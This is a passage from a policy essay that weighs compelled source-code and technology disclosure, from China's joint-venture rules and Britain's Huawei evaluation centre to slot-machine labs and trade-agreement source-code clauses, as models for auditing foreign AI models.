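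The European Union filed its own complaint, DS549, in June 2018. The WTO summary of it, reproduced by Intellectual Property Watch (2018), is also mostly about licensing contracts. In December the EU widened the case to the joint-venture rules. According to International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *New EU Consultations Request on (Alleged) Chinese Forced Technology Transfer* (2018), the new claims relied on paragraph 7.3 of China's WTO accession protocol, in which China promised not to make the right to import or invest conditional on technology transfer. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, argued that China forced or induced European companies to transfer technology to their joint ventures in exchange for official approvals, and made foreign companies carry out research in China.

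This was a more direct challenge to technology transfer as a condition of market entry, but the EU would have had to show that the state was behind a private partner's request for technology. Yu quotes Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir, who have written a book on China and the WTO, as saying that China's promise covers only demands from the government, so China is not liable if a private partner asks for the technology.

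China changed its rules before any panel had ruled. In March 2019 it adopted a Foreign Investment Law, and Article 22 forbids officials to force technology transfer by administrative means. That month the government also deleted the licensing clauses the United States had challenged, and in April it barred officials from making a licence conditional on a transfer. Qin calls Article 22 the first mention of forced technology transfer in Chinese legislation and thinks it can be read as a gesture of compromise, since Beijing had never admitted the problem existed. The United States suspended its case, and the panel's authority lapsed in June 2021 without a ruling. When Yu wrote in 2022, the EU's case was still in consultations.

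In January 2020 the United States and China signed the Phase One agreement, a partial settlement of their trade war. Its chapter on technology transfer commits each side to let the other's companies operate in its market without pressure to hand over technology. Transfers must be voluntary and on market terms, and neither government may require a transfer, formally or informally, as a condition of approval.

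In 2024, American officials gave these changes a mixed review. *Section 301 Tariffs Increase for Strategic Sectors After USTR Review*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, reports that they credited China with new legal prohibitions and with penalties for revealing foreign companies' secrets. They also thought American tariffs had helped end joint-venture requirements, especially for car makers. But they cited evidence that unfair practices persisted, and another law firm, Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, reports that they concluded some had become worse. The United States kept its tariffs and raised several of them.

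The disagreement had not narrowed by 2025. In *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China's State Council Information Office maintained that China opposes forced technology transfer in any form and had kept its Phase One promises. It also presented China's royalty payments to American owners of intellectual property as steadily increasing, but its own table shows them rising from $7.41 billion in 2017 to $9.17 billion in 2019 and then falling to $7.10 billion in 2023. Royalties are also a poor measure of coercion, because a company can be paid for technology it did not want to transfer.

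That December, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, sent comments to a new US investigation into whether China had honoured the agreement. ITIF (2025) said that China still forced foreign investors to transfer technology. China had changed its written rules by then, and Tesla, for example, owned its Chinese factories outright. It is much harder to establish what officials ask for in meetings. A promise that a ministry will use a model's weights only for safety testing would be about as hard to check.

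### What the local companies learned

Economists have instead looked for traces of foreign technology in Chinese products and in the wider economy. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) built a model of the world economy in which companies invest in know-how that they can use in many countries at once. To produce in China, a multinational has to give up some of that know-how in return. They used Chinese patents to decide what a typical deal looked like, and data on foreign investment in China to estimate the model's other main quantities. They compared the world economy with and without the policy, and found that the policy had significantly affected innovation and welfare worldwide.

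The policy discourages innovation because a company that expects to lose part of an invention's value has less reason to invest in the next one. Estimates of the size of this effect depend on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe a China that never had the policy.

In the 2020 working paper *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li compared the strengths and weaknesses of car models made by joint ventures with those of the Chinese partners' own brands. If a joint venture's cars had unusually good engines but mediocre interiors, for example, they checked whether the Chinese partner's own cars did too. They looked at these patterns because overall improvement after foreign companies arrived would not have been enough evidence, since Chinese cars might have improved anyway.

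Chinese brands tended to resemble joint ventures that shared their owner, as well as joint ventures located nearby. The researchers checked whether this was because similar companies had chosen each other as partners or sold to the same customers, and concluded that it was not. Using data on parts suppliers and on workers changing jobs, they found that both helped spread knowledge. Neither channel depended on shared ownership, because a supplier that learned to make a better part for a joint venture could sell it to any car maker, and an engineer could take a job with any of them.

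This weakens the claim that Chinese companies needed forced joint ventures to learn, because much of the learning could have happened with wholly foreign-owned factories. It is more troubling for anyone who hopes to confine disclosed technology to its official recipient. The partner was the only Chinese company with a formal right to the technology, but some of the knowledge still reached its competitors.

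Knowledge of how to make cars spreads slowly, because an engineer who changes jobs takes along some experience and perhaps a few documents, and the new employer still needs a factory and years of practice. Someone who leaves with an AI model's weights, however, has the whole model. The knowledge of how to train its successor is more like the car engineer's, and an auditor who studies training code and talks to the developer's staff would inevitably learn some of it.

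### The case for sharing technology

Many governments considered the spread of know-how to local producers a legitimate goal long before the dispute with China, and still do. Yu traces the argument to the years after decolonisation, when newly independent states began to question whether the intellectual property rules that colonial powers had accepted on their behalf served their interests. In 1961 Brazil introduced a United Nations resolution on the role of patents in transferring technology to poorer countries. Some rich countries had also once done without patents, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, which offered no patent protection when they became founding members of the main international patent treaty.

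In the late 1970s, developing countries pressed for an international code of conduct on technology transfer. They complained that suppliers sold them old technology in packages that didn't suit their needs, under contracts that kept them dependent. They wanted to restrict fourteen practices, including limits on the buyer's own research, payments that continued after the underlying rights expired, and grant-back clauses, which oblige a buyer to hand its improvements to the supplier. The licensing rules that China adopted in 2001 dealt with several of the same practices, so they look more like one country's version of the code that developing countries had failed to get than a scheme to take American companies' secrets.

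The negotiations broke down in 1985. The Reagan administration opposed the developing countries' demands, and a debt crisis had left many of those countries more anxious to attract foreign investors than to control them. Article 66.2 of TRIPS later required rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries. WTO members confirmed in 2001 that this obligation was mandatory, but Yu finds that the poorest countries have received little beyond occasional legal and technical help. Yu also thinks American rights holders may be lucky that their government did not pursue the case against China to the end, since a defeat would have supported other countries' demands for technology.

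The main objections are that compelled sharing discourages invention, as the model by Holmes and colleagues implies, and that a country can often learn as much from foreign factories it lets in without requiring them to share technology. The car study supports the second objection only in part, because shared ownership seemed to add some learning. A country with a large market and capable engineers, such as China, is also far better placed to gain from such a policy than a small, poor one, which foreign companies can ignore.

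A state can have excellent reasons to want a foreign technology and still learn nothing about whether it is safe, so proving that forced transfer helps development would not show that it works as an audit. Development and auditing can also compete for the same people. In a country with a small AI industry, most of those able to examine an advanced model may work for the companies that would most like to copy it. A ministry that wants competent auditors might have to hire them, because it might find nobody qualified who is independent. Foreign auditors could fill the gap, but then the country's own engineers would learn less.

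### Why none of it amounted to an audit

There is no sign that any of these arrangements produced a safety finding. The American investigators had no reason to look for one, but China had reason to mention any it had, because a list of dangerous foreign products caught by its officials would have helped answer the charge that they wanted the technology for local industry. In its 2025 defence, the State Council Information Office describes the transfers as voluntary business deals and does not claim that they helped anyone judge safety. Chinese agencies may well have found faults while reviewing foreign plants or products, but any such findings played no part in the public dispute, and buyers elsewhere could not have acted on them.

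The car study comes closest to a systematic assessment of the products, and it didn't depend on compelled disclosure. It measured quality using surveys by the market research company J.D. Power, in which car owners could report what had broken without needing engineering drawings.

The old licensing rules would have been especially unsuitable for an audit. Suppose an auditor receives a model's weights and fine-tunes them to test for hidden dangerous knowledge. The auditor could claim rights in the altered model, which might be more dangerous than the original, under a rule that gives improvements to whoever makes them. It could also keep running the model under a rule that lets the recipient continue after the contract expires. An audit contract would have to deny the auditor commercial rights in anything made during the tests and require it to destroy every copy it holds at the end.

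Some rules that came out of the dispute are much closer to what an audit needs. Chinese law now requires officials to keep foreign investors' business secrets confidential and provides for punishment if they don't. Under the Phase One agreement, regulators may ask companies only for the confidential information they need, must limit access to staff who need to see it, and may not show it to outside experts who compete with the company. An importing state could apply the same terms to AI auditors and also bar them from working for a rival developer for a year or two after the audit.

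Those rules protect the company. The parts of an audit that protect the public are its stated criteria and reported conclusion, and the Chinese arrangements required neither. Once a joint-venture partner could build the product itself, the policy required nothing more of it.

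## When governments have reviewed source code for security or integrity

Governments outside China have demanded source code in order to inspect it. Their record is a fairer test than China's joint-venture rules, which were not designed to check product safety, of whether disclosed material reaches independent and competent auditors. The most detailed record comes from Britain, where vetted specialists spent years reading code from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and an oversight board published the results.

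### Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government about the risks of using its equipment in important networks. Huawei owned the centre and had to agree to its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the final say over which products the centre examined.

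According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. One recruit failed the clearance process and had to leave. When the centre moved to a new building, British security teams checked that it was secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters checked that it could safely hold all of the company's source code.

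The head of the NCSC chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government and the phone companies. Every year the board had the accountants Ernst & Young check that Huawei's headquarters wasn't influencing the centre through its money, hiring or choice of work. In the audit for 2018 they found one minor weakness, that Huawei sometimes missed agreed deadlines for supplying equipment and code. The NCSC, not the accountants, reviewed the quality of the technical work.

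An auditor owned by the company it audits would normally rank near the bottom for independence. The Banbury centre's harsh findings suggest that the vetting and the outside control of its work made up for much of that weakness.

### What the reviewers found

In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. Many were both serious and basic, such as default passwords and weak cryptography.

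The centre's study of the software in a 4G base station shows what reviewers can learn from code. One version of the software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library. These came from four different releases, and there were another 304 partial copies. A programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily have left it in the others. The next major version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

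The analysts also checked how the software copied data from one part of memory to another. Some standard copying functions don't check that the data fits into the space reserved for it, so an attacker can send too much and overwrite something important. Huawei's own rules required safer functions. In the finished program for a circuit board that handled messages from outside, the analysts counted over 5,000 direct uses of the safer memory-copying functions and over 600 of the unsafe ones.

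Worse, some lines of the source code redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone who relied on the names when reading the rest of the code. The board concluded that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one, so reviewers can rarely determine motive from the code alone. They can still tell the phone companies what to protect, since hackers from any country could exploit the flaws.

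The centre normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw, as it did in 2019, so that British networks had time to protect themselves. GCHQ also spies on foreign networks, so other countries with the same equipment had to trust it not to exploit the delay.

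Getting Huawei to improve its engineering was much harder than finding the faults. The NCSC's predecessor first demanded in 2010 that the company keep proper track of its code and tools. In 2016 the centre wrote a report on many of the remaining problems, and Huawei rejected the findings. The board found the same problems two years later. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the board never saw a detailed plan it could assess.

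In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major flaw in the process, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code. By the end of 2020 Huawei had dealt with all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). But the centre kept finding problems, and the oversight board saw no overall improvement in quality over the year.

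### Matching the reviewed code to the running code

The British reviewers read source code, but networks run binaries, the machine-readable programs that a compiler produces from source code. A binary depends on both the source code and the build environment (the compiler, its settings and the other software it uses). An honest review of the source code reveals little about the network if Huawei built the binaries from something else.

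To link the source code it reviewed to the program Huawei shipped, the centre had to build the program from its own copy of the code and compare the result with the shipped version. Differences were acceptable if Huawei could explain them. The board calls this binary equivalence. It depends on whether reviewers can recreate the build environment and whether the compiler produces the same output each time.

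Huawei's process met neither condition. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and many could not easily be recreated in Banbury. Some of its tools could turn the same source code into different programs. Components with the same version number differed significantly. As a result, in March 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the board still could not be confident that the reviewers had read the code running in British networks. Huawei had achieved a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British phone company could install it because it depended on other software versions they didn't have.

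A year later the centre had confirmed equivalence for eight builds, but it had done this through a special project. The NCSC wanted Huawei's ordinary process to produce matching builds every time. Huawei promised that all official releases for British phone companies would match from December 2020.

Huawei also supplied too many versions of its products. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of the same 5G base station for four phone companies, and Huawei's patches sometimes changed a large part of a product. The company maintained that the versions came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on reviews in other countries. An importing state that wants to use another country's AI audit would likewise need to know that both countries were getting the same model.

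### How the British review lost its footing

The centre's findings did not lead directly to a ban. The board offered "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and phone companies went on using the equipment. American sanctions did far more to end the arrangement.

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The restrictions also affected the Banbury centre because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. A new American rule in May 2020 appeared to stop Huawei from sending the centre designs and binaries made with American technology. The NCSC analysed the rule and concluded that Britain's strategy for managing the risk was "not viable" while this lasted.

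Huawei transferred the centre to a separate company in November 2020, which took the centre off the list. But the sanctions also forced Huawei to redesign its products without American technology. The NCSC expected the new equipment to be built with untested tools and to take much more effort to examine, and it doubted that the centre could hire enough people.

In October 2022 the UK government ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). An earlier version of the order, the *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction*, would have allowed some modified equipment if the operator, taking account of the centre's evaluation, reasonably considered it at least as good as other manufacturers' products. That test would have been awkward to apply because the centre examined only Huawei's equipment. Its reports couldn't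 establish whether Huawei's code was worse than that of rivals that nobody had inspected as closely.

The Huawei watchdog's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans reported in *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* that the government later closed the oversight committee in favour of "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

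### Reviews by invitation

Microsoft voluntarily lets some governments inspect its source code. The first to join its Government Security Program, which started in January 2003, included NATO and a Russian organisation acting with the approval of the state communications agency, according to Microsoft (2003). Redmond Channel Partner's *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office* (2004) reports that about 60 of 193 governments were eligible. The main requirement was that a country's laws and policies discourage its government from appropriating Microsoft's intellectual property.

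More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. They can view selected code through a read-only web portal or visit one of four secure centres for deeper inspection. When the Singapore centre opened, Techgoondu (2016) reported that governments could use their own analysis tools there. Microsoft's *Online Access to Source Code* says agencies typically have to study the code online before they visit, and lists looking for vulnerabilities as one possible activity.

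Microsoft's programme has lasted for more than twenty years, which suggests that a large company can show its code to many governments, including rivals of its home country, without giving them a copy to keep. But the programme only provides access and leaves the rest of the audit to those governments. Microsoft's description of it includes no standard that the code must meet and no requirement that anyone publish a verdict.

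In 2022 TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, proposed a more ambitious review to the American government. The American software company Oracle would inspect TikTok's source code, compile it and deliver the finished app to the app stores. This would have avoided much of the trouble the British had with Huawei, because a reviewer that builds the program itself knows which code went into it.

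The government was not convinced. In 2024 the Justice Department told a federal appeals court that TikTok's code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so Oracle would have had to automate most of the review. TikTok's engineers would also have kept changing the code during that time.

Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later, a joint venture took over the American app. Oracle owns 15% of the venture and is also responsible for checking the app's code. Oracle is probably still competent to do this, but it is less independent than it was, because it would lose money if it found a fault serious enough to stop the service.

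### When the reviewers have other uses for a flaw

Russia required companies to let authorities review the source code of foreign security products, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, before importing and selling them, according to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017). Cisco, IBM and SAP were among those that agreed. The stated purpose was to find back doors, or hidden ways into a system, that foreign spy agencies might have arranged. The Japan Times (2017), which carried the same investigation, reported that the requests had increased since 2014 and that the inspections also gave Russia a chance to find vulnerabilities.

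Russia's reviewing agencies were the Federal Security Service (FSB), which the United States blamed for several cyberattacks, and FSTEC, a defence agency concerned with cyber espionage and state secrets. They examined more than 28 Western products, according to SiliconANGLE's *US tech firms allowed Russia's government to view their source code* (2017). PYMNTS's *US Tech Companies Are Turning Over Source Code To Access Russian Market* reports the companies' defence that the reviews took place in secure locations where nobody could copy or alter the code. Those restrictions make it harder to steal a whole product, but a vulnerability may involve only a few lines of code, which a skilled reviewer can remember.

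One review covered ArcSight, a program that the American military and others used to monitor networks for signs of attack. Fortune (2017) reported that Echelon, a company with close ties to the Russian military, had reviewed ArcSight's code for FSTEC, and that the White House had warned American technology companies about such reviews. If Echelon found a way to stop the program from detecting attacks, Russia would have had a good reason to keep it secret. The reporting showed that Echelon had the opportunity to look for such a flaw, but didn't connect a particular attack to a review.

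Companies that refused risked losing the Russian market, because the authorities could reject their products or delay approval indefinitely. The Hindu quotes Roszel Thomsen, a lawyer who advised American companies on Russian import rules: "Some companies do refuse. Others look at the potential market and take the risk." Fudzilla names Symantec, the maker of Norton antivirus, as one that stopped cooperating. Symantec objected that one of the testing laboratories was not independent enough of the Russian government. Other American companies lobbied their own government in early 2017 to soften a ban on dealing with the FSB, according to Reuters' *Tech Giants Have Been Lobbying to Soften a Ban on Working With Russian Spies* (2017).

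A Chinese rule lets the government learn of software flaws without conducting its own review. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner. The ministry therefore usually learns of a flaw while it is still exploitable.

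Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry has to share the reports with the police ministry and with China's national cyber emergency centre. The centre runs its own database, and its partners have access to the reports. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem. Cary and Del Rosso inferred this from regulations and membership lists, which show who can receive a report but not what the recipients do with it.

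There is also some evidence that the reported flaws are used. Microsoft observed Chinese hacking groups using more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and considered the rule a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concludes that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities that companies and researchers submit to the government. The commission advises the U.S. Congress, so it is not a neutral observer, but its conclusion is consistent with the distribution lists.

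The intelligence ministry also runs a separate database to which 151 cybersecurity companies contribute. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that the companies provide at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, an analysis by the American security company Recorded Future, adds that contributors can earn money, honorary titles and preferential access to government contracts.

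The reviewers in Russia may well have been competent, and so may the Chinese agencies that receive vulnerability reports. But if they would rather exploit a flaw than see it fixed, their competence makes the arrangement more dangerous for users elsewhere. An AI auditor's list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would also need careful handling. The developer can use the list to repair the model, but until it does, anyone else who obtains the list can use it to get answers the model is supposed to refuse.

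### India's phones and cameras

Kalra and Vengattil report in *Exclusive-India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* that, under India's disputed proposal, smartphone manufacturers would carry out a complete security assessment and Indian laboratories would then check their claims by reviewing the source code. Manufacturers would also have to tell a government centre about major updates before releasing them, and the centre could test the updates.

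MAIT, the manufacturers' association, objected in a confidential document that code review was impossible because of secrecy and privacy. It also thought advance notice of updates was impractical because security fixes have to go out quickly. Apple had refused a Chinese request for its source code between 2014 and 2016.

The Wire reports that the government's fact-checking service called the story "fake". PTI's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026) reports that MAIT pointed to the memorandum that had dropped code review. According to *No demand for source code, say phone makers*, phones were exempt from the certification scheme while officials and the industry discussed which standards were practical. India therefore has no results from phone reviews to judge.

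Since April 2025, India has required internet-connected cameras to pass government testing before manufacturers can sell them there. Manufacturers run software tools on their own source code and give the laboratories the reports, according to Aaj News' *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025). The laboratories can ask for the code itself if a camera communicates by a proprietary method instead of a standard one such as Wi-Fi. The tests also cover features such as encrypted video and digitally signed firmware, according to asmag. Firmware is the built-in software that runs the camera, and a signature lets the camera reject software that the manufacturer hasn't approved.

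These checks are specific, but the laboratories couldn't keep up with them. The testing agency could handle 28 applications at a time. By late May 2025 it had 342 applications and had finished testing 35, only one of them from a foreign company. One Chinese manufacturer complained that it also had to submit cameras for retesting after firmware upgrades.

Some in government may not have minded the delays. In *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*, Krishnan (2026) argues that security is only part of the reason for the policy, which also favours Indian suppliers and local manufacturing. In April 2026, India barred Chinese companies from selling such cameras. Many governments share its concerns about Chinese cameras, and a state can sincerely want both security and a domestic industry. But a foreign company whose application fails or is never reviewed can't easily tell which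 aim was responsible.

### Slot machines and voting machines

Gambling regulators have a more settled system. In many places, a manufacturer must send a new slot machine and its source code to an approved independent laboratory before any casino may use it. The manufacturer usually pays for the tests, but the regulator decides which laboratories to accept and what they must check.

Some rules are exact enough to check with arithmetic. Nevada requires slot machines to return, on average, at least 75% of the money players bet. If a one-dollar bet wins aᵢ dollars with probability pᵢ, the average return is R = Σ pᵢaᵢ. The laboratory can calculate R from the program and its table of prizes, and the machine fails if R is below 0.75. The laboratory also has to check that the program draws results with the stated probabilities, and the source code is very useful for this.

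Once the laboratory has approved a program, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Changing even one character of the program almost certainly changes the hash. An inspector can later check the program in a casino's machine without reading the code again, by calculating its hash and comparing it with the approved hash.

Even this system depends on trustworthy people and repeated checks. In the 1990s a programmer at Nevada's gambling regulator used his inside access to rig slot machines and predict the results of a keno game. The security chief of an association that ran American lotteries fixed draws with a program that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates. Investigators found the program on a machine that had passed an outside security audit, and concluded that it had been installed after the audit.

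The Election Assistance Commission, a US federal agency, accredits private laboratories to test voting machines against published guidelines. A laboratory reviews the source code and produces an official build, whose hashes election officials can compare with those of the software on their own machines. Manufacturers must submit later changes for approval. The federal scheme is voluntary, but many states require some or all of it.

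Accreditation doesn't guarantee a good review. In 2007 California's secretary of state had university teams examine voting systems that had already passed laboratory testing. With access to the source code, the teams found serious weaknesses in all three systems they studied. The state withdrew its approval, then restored it with strict conditions. The teams looked for ways to attack the machines, whereas the laboratories had mainly tested whether the machines met a standard. An AI regulator would probably want both kinds of examination.

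### Which conditions an AI model could meet

Code review has been most useful when reviewers checked the code against a narrow standard and had no use for the flaws they found except to report them. It has also required a way to confirm that the version in use was the one approved, and an authority that could keep a failed product off the market. Reviews of slot machines come close to meeting all of these conditions. Reviews of a large AI model that its developer updates every few weeks could meet some of them.

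A regulator could write narrow standards for the ordinary software around a model, such as a rule that every request must pass through a specified filter. The model has no equivalent of the formula for R, because nobody can list all the requests it might receive and calculate the chance of a harmful answer. The regulator would have to choose tests and a passing score. Narrower tests would be easier to apply consistently but could miss more dangerous behaviour.

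Neutral reviewers are possible in principle. A regulator could accredit private laboratories to review AI, as gambling regulators do for slot machines, and choose the laboratory for each review so that developers can't pick a lenient one. Finding staff would be harder. The Banbury centre needed almost 40 security-cleared specialists for one manufacturer's products, and the NCSC still worried about recruitment.

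Confirming that the version reviewed is the version in use should be easier with weights than it was with Huawei's code. Weights don't need a compiler, so the auditor can test the same file the developer runs, and a hash would expose any change to it. But while a casino inspector can open a slot machine, most customers use a commercial AI model through the developer's own computers, where an outsider can't calculate the hash of the running model. Researchers are working on ways to prove remotely which model is running. Any such proof would also have to cover the standing instructions, filters and routing rules, since the developer can change how the product behaves without changing the weights.

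Frequent updates are a bigger problem. When a company patches ordinary software, reviewers can compare the old and new source code and focus on the lines that changed. When a developer trains a model further, nearly every weight may change. An auditor can calculate each change exactly and still not know whether the model has become more likely to help with a weapon. To find out, the auditor has to test the new model. If the tests take six weeks and updates arrive every four, the approval will always apply to a model that customers no longer use.

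A regulator could require developers to keep an approved version in service for some minimum period, but this would also delay repairs. With Huawei's broadband equipment, for example, leaving the old flaws in place was dangerous, but the repair introduced a new one. A more practical rule might allow urgent filter changes immediately, require a short set of tests after minor retraining, and require the full examination only for new models. An independent party would have to decide which changes counted as minor, because developers would have an incentive to classify most changes that way.

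An importing state can legally refuse approval, but refusing becomes harder once people depend on the product. In 2020 the NCSC thought the risk from Huawei's newly redesigned equipment was high enough to justify keeping it out of Britain entirely. It did not recommend a complete ban because there were so few other suppliers that a ban would itself have harmed the security and resilience of British networks. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on one of a handful of advanced AI models could face the same problem, so its regulator would do better to examine a model before hospitals and banks adopt it.

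## What trade agreements forbid and what they allow

A regulator that wants to examine a foreign AI model before hospitals and banks adopt it may find that its own government has promised not to ask for the source code. More than forty countries, counting EU members, have signed trade agreements with a source-code clause. The argument's third claim, that trade law allows states to require disclosure, is therefore true in some places and doubtful in others, depending on which agreement applies and whether the state asks for code or weights.

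### How the clause spread

Negotiators wrote the clause to counter forced technology transfer. Some countries require access to source code as a condition of doing business, and American trade officials treated this as part of the wider problem of forced transfer in China, according to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation*. An early version of the clause appeared in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The United States left that pact before it took effect, but the eleven remaining countries kept the clause in its 2018 successor, the CPTPP. The USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in July 2020, has a stricter version. A 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan largely copies the USMCA version.

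So far the source-code clause has mostly restricted governments that nobody accuses of forcing technology transfer. The EU, Britain, Japan and the United States have put it into agreements with each other. Irion explains that they regard it as a gold standard and hope that wide adoption will strengthen their position in later negotiations with other countries. China, the main target, opposed such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization. It also belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a pact of fifteen Asia-Pacific countries that has no source-code clause.

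The WTO talks on electronic commerce, which involved 86 members when Irion wrote in 2022, could have made the clause a nearly global rule. Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the United States supported it, while China and many developing countries opposed it. In October 2023, the Biden administration withdrew American support for the proposals on source code and data flows because it wanted to leave room for the domestic debate about regulating technology companies. SIIA, a software industry association, joined other business groups in protesting that the reversal legitimised digital protectionism. The text WTO negotiators published in July 2024 left source code out. In 2026, 67 members adopted an interim route towards an agreement on electronic commerce, according to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a page kept by ICPA, an association of trade-compliance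 professionals.

The American reversal applied only to proposals at the WTO, so the USMCA clause stayed in force. The European Union also kept negotiating such clauses, including one in a digital trade agreement with Singapore that it published in 2026. The second Trump administration resumed seeking these protections in its bilateral deals. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia bars Malaysia from making American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. That wording would be much harder to get around than a clause about source code alone, because a model's weights are plainly proprietary and arguably a technology.

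### What each clause covers

Small differences between the clauses determine whether a regulator can inspect anything. The text of the USMCA clause is in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), and Irion reprints those of the CPTPP and the EU's agreement with Britain. The India-EU clause is in *Digital Trade* (2026), from India's Department of Commerce, a version that lawyers may still revise before signature. For the India-UK agreement, the table uses the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade* and Kushe (2026), *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*. Each agreement protects software that belongs to people or companies from the other member countries, so the clause doesn't apply when a government wants code from its own companies.

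| Agreement | What governments may not demand | Algorithms | Exceptions that matter for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Source code as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use. Applies only to mass-market software and not to critical infrastructure | Not mentioned | Commercial contracts, patent matters and orders to change the code. No exception for a regulator that wants to read it |
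| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Source code as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use | Covered when the source code expresses them | Regulators and courts may demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| EU-UK, Article 207 | Source code, whether or not it is a condition of sale | Not mentioned | Courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public's safety online. Certification has to meet the agreement's general or security exceptions |
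| India-UK, Article 12.15 | Source code, in the UK government's summary | Covered inside source code but not in other forms, such as documentation, according to Kushe | Investigations, inspections, enforcement and court cases, with a footnote on "algorithmic accountability" |
| India-EU, Article 9.9 | Source code as a condition for import, export, distribution, sale or use | Not mentioned | Regulators, courts and certification bodies may demand code for inspection and similar purposes, even as a condition of sale |
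| RCEP | No clause | No clause | None needed |

The phrase about conditions matters because governments can demand code in other ways. Suppose a law fines any AI developer that refuses to show its code on request, but never stops it from selling. Under the USMCA or the CPTPP, the government could argue that this is not a condition for anything. The developer would reply that a duty imposed on everyone who sells is a condition of selling, whatever the penalty. The EU-UK clause rules out the government's argument because it forbids the requirement itself. Listing import, export, distribution, sale and use seems more likely to open gaps in a more general ban than to close them, because a demand unconnected with anything on the list falls outside the clause. Kushe thinks the list closes gaps.

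The CPTPP clause covers less software than the others, but it gives regulators fewer express rights over the software it does cover. A chatbot that anyone can subscribe to is presumably mass-market software, while a system built for one bank may not be. If the clause applies, a regulator may order the developer to change the code to comply with the law, but the regulator has no express right to read the code to decide what needs changing or to check the result.

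The EU's recent agreements allow regulators more access to source code than its 2020 agreement with Britain. Under the EU-Australia text, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Australia* (2026), regulators and conformity assessment bodies may have access to source code "at any time" for an inspection or examination. A conformity assessment body checks whether a product meets legal requirements and is often a private laboratory. The purposes of access expressly include preventing discrimination and bias. European negotiators therefore no longer seem to think that protecting software companies requires a general ban on looking at their code.

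These clauses don't affect most outside-the-box access, because training data, safety test results, incident logs and board minutes are not source code. An importing state could require a developer to deliver all of them before a sale, although other parts of an agreement, such as the rules on trade secrets or equal treatment, might limit how it did so. The earlier experiments showed that these records are often what an auditor needs most.

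The source code clause should also allow auditors to question a model through its interface, because they see the model's answers and not the interface's code. Irion disagrees, concluding that the clause protects interfaces from compulsory access because they are themselves written in source code. On that reading, even black-box testing could break a trade rule. The objection is stronger when a government makes a company build a standard interface or open up an internal one, because the company may then have to reveal how that software is organised.

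### Whether weights are source code

None of the agreements that Irion examined defines source code. A tribunal would have to interpret the term under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If a state demanded a model's weights, the ordinary meaning of "source code" would favour the state, but the treaty's purpose would favour the developer.

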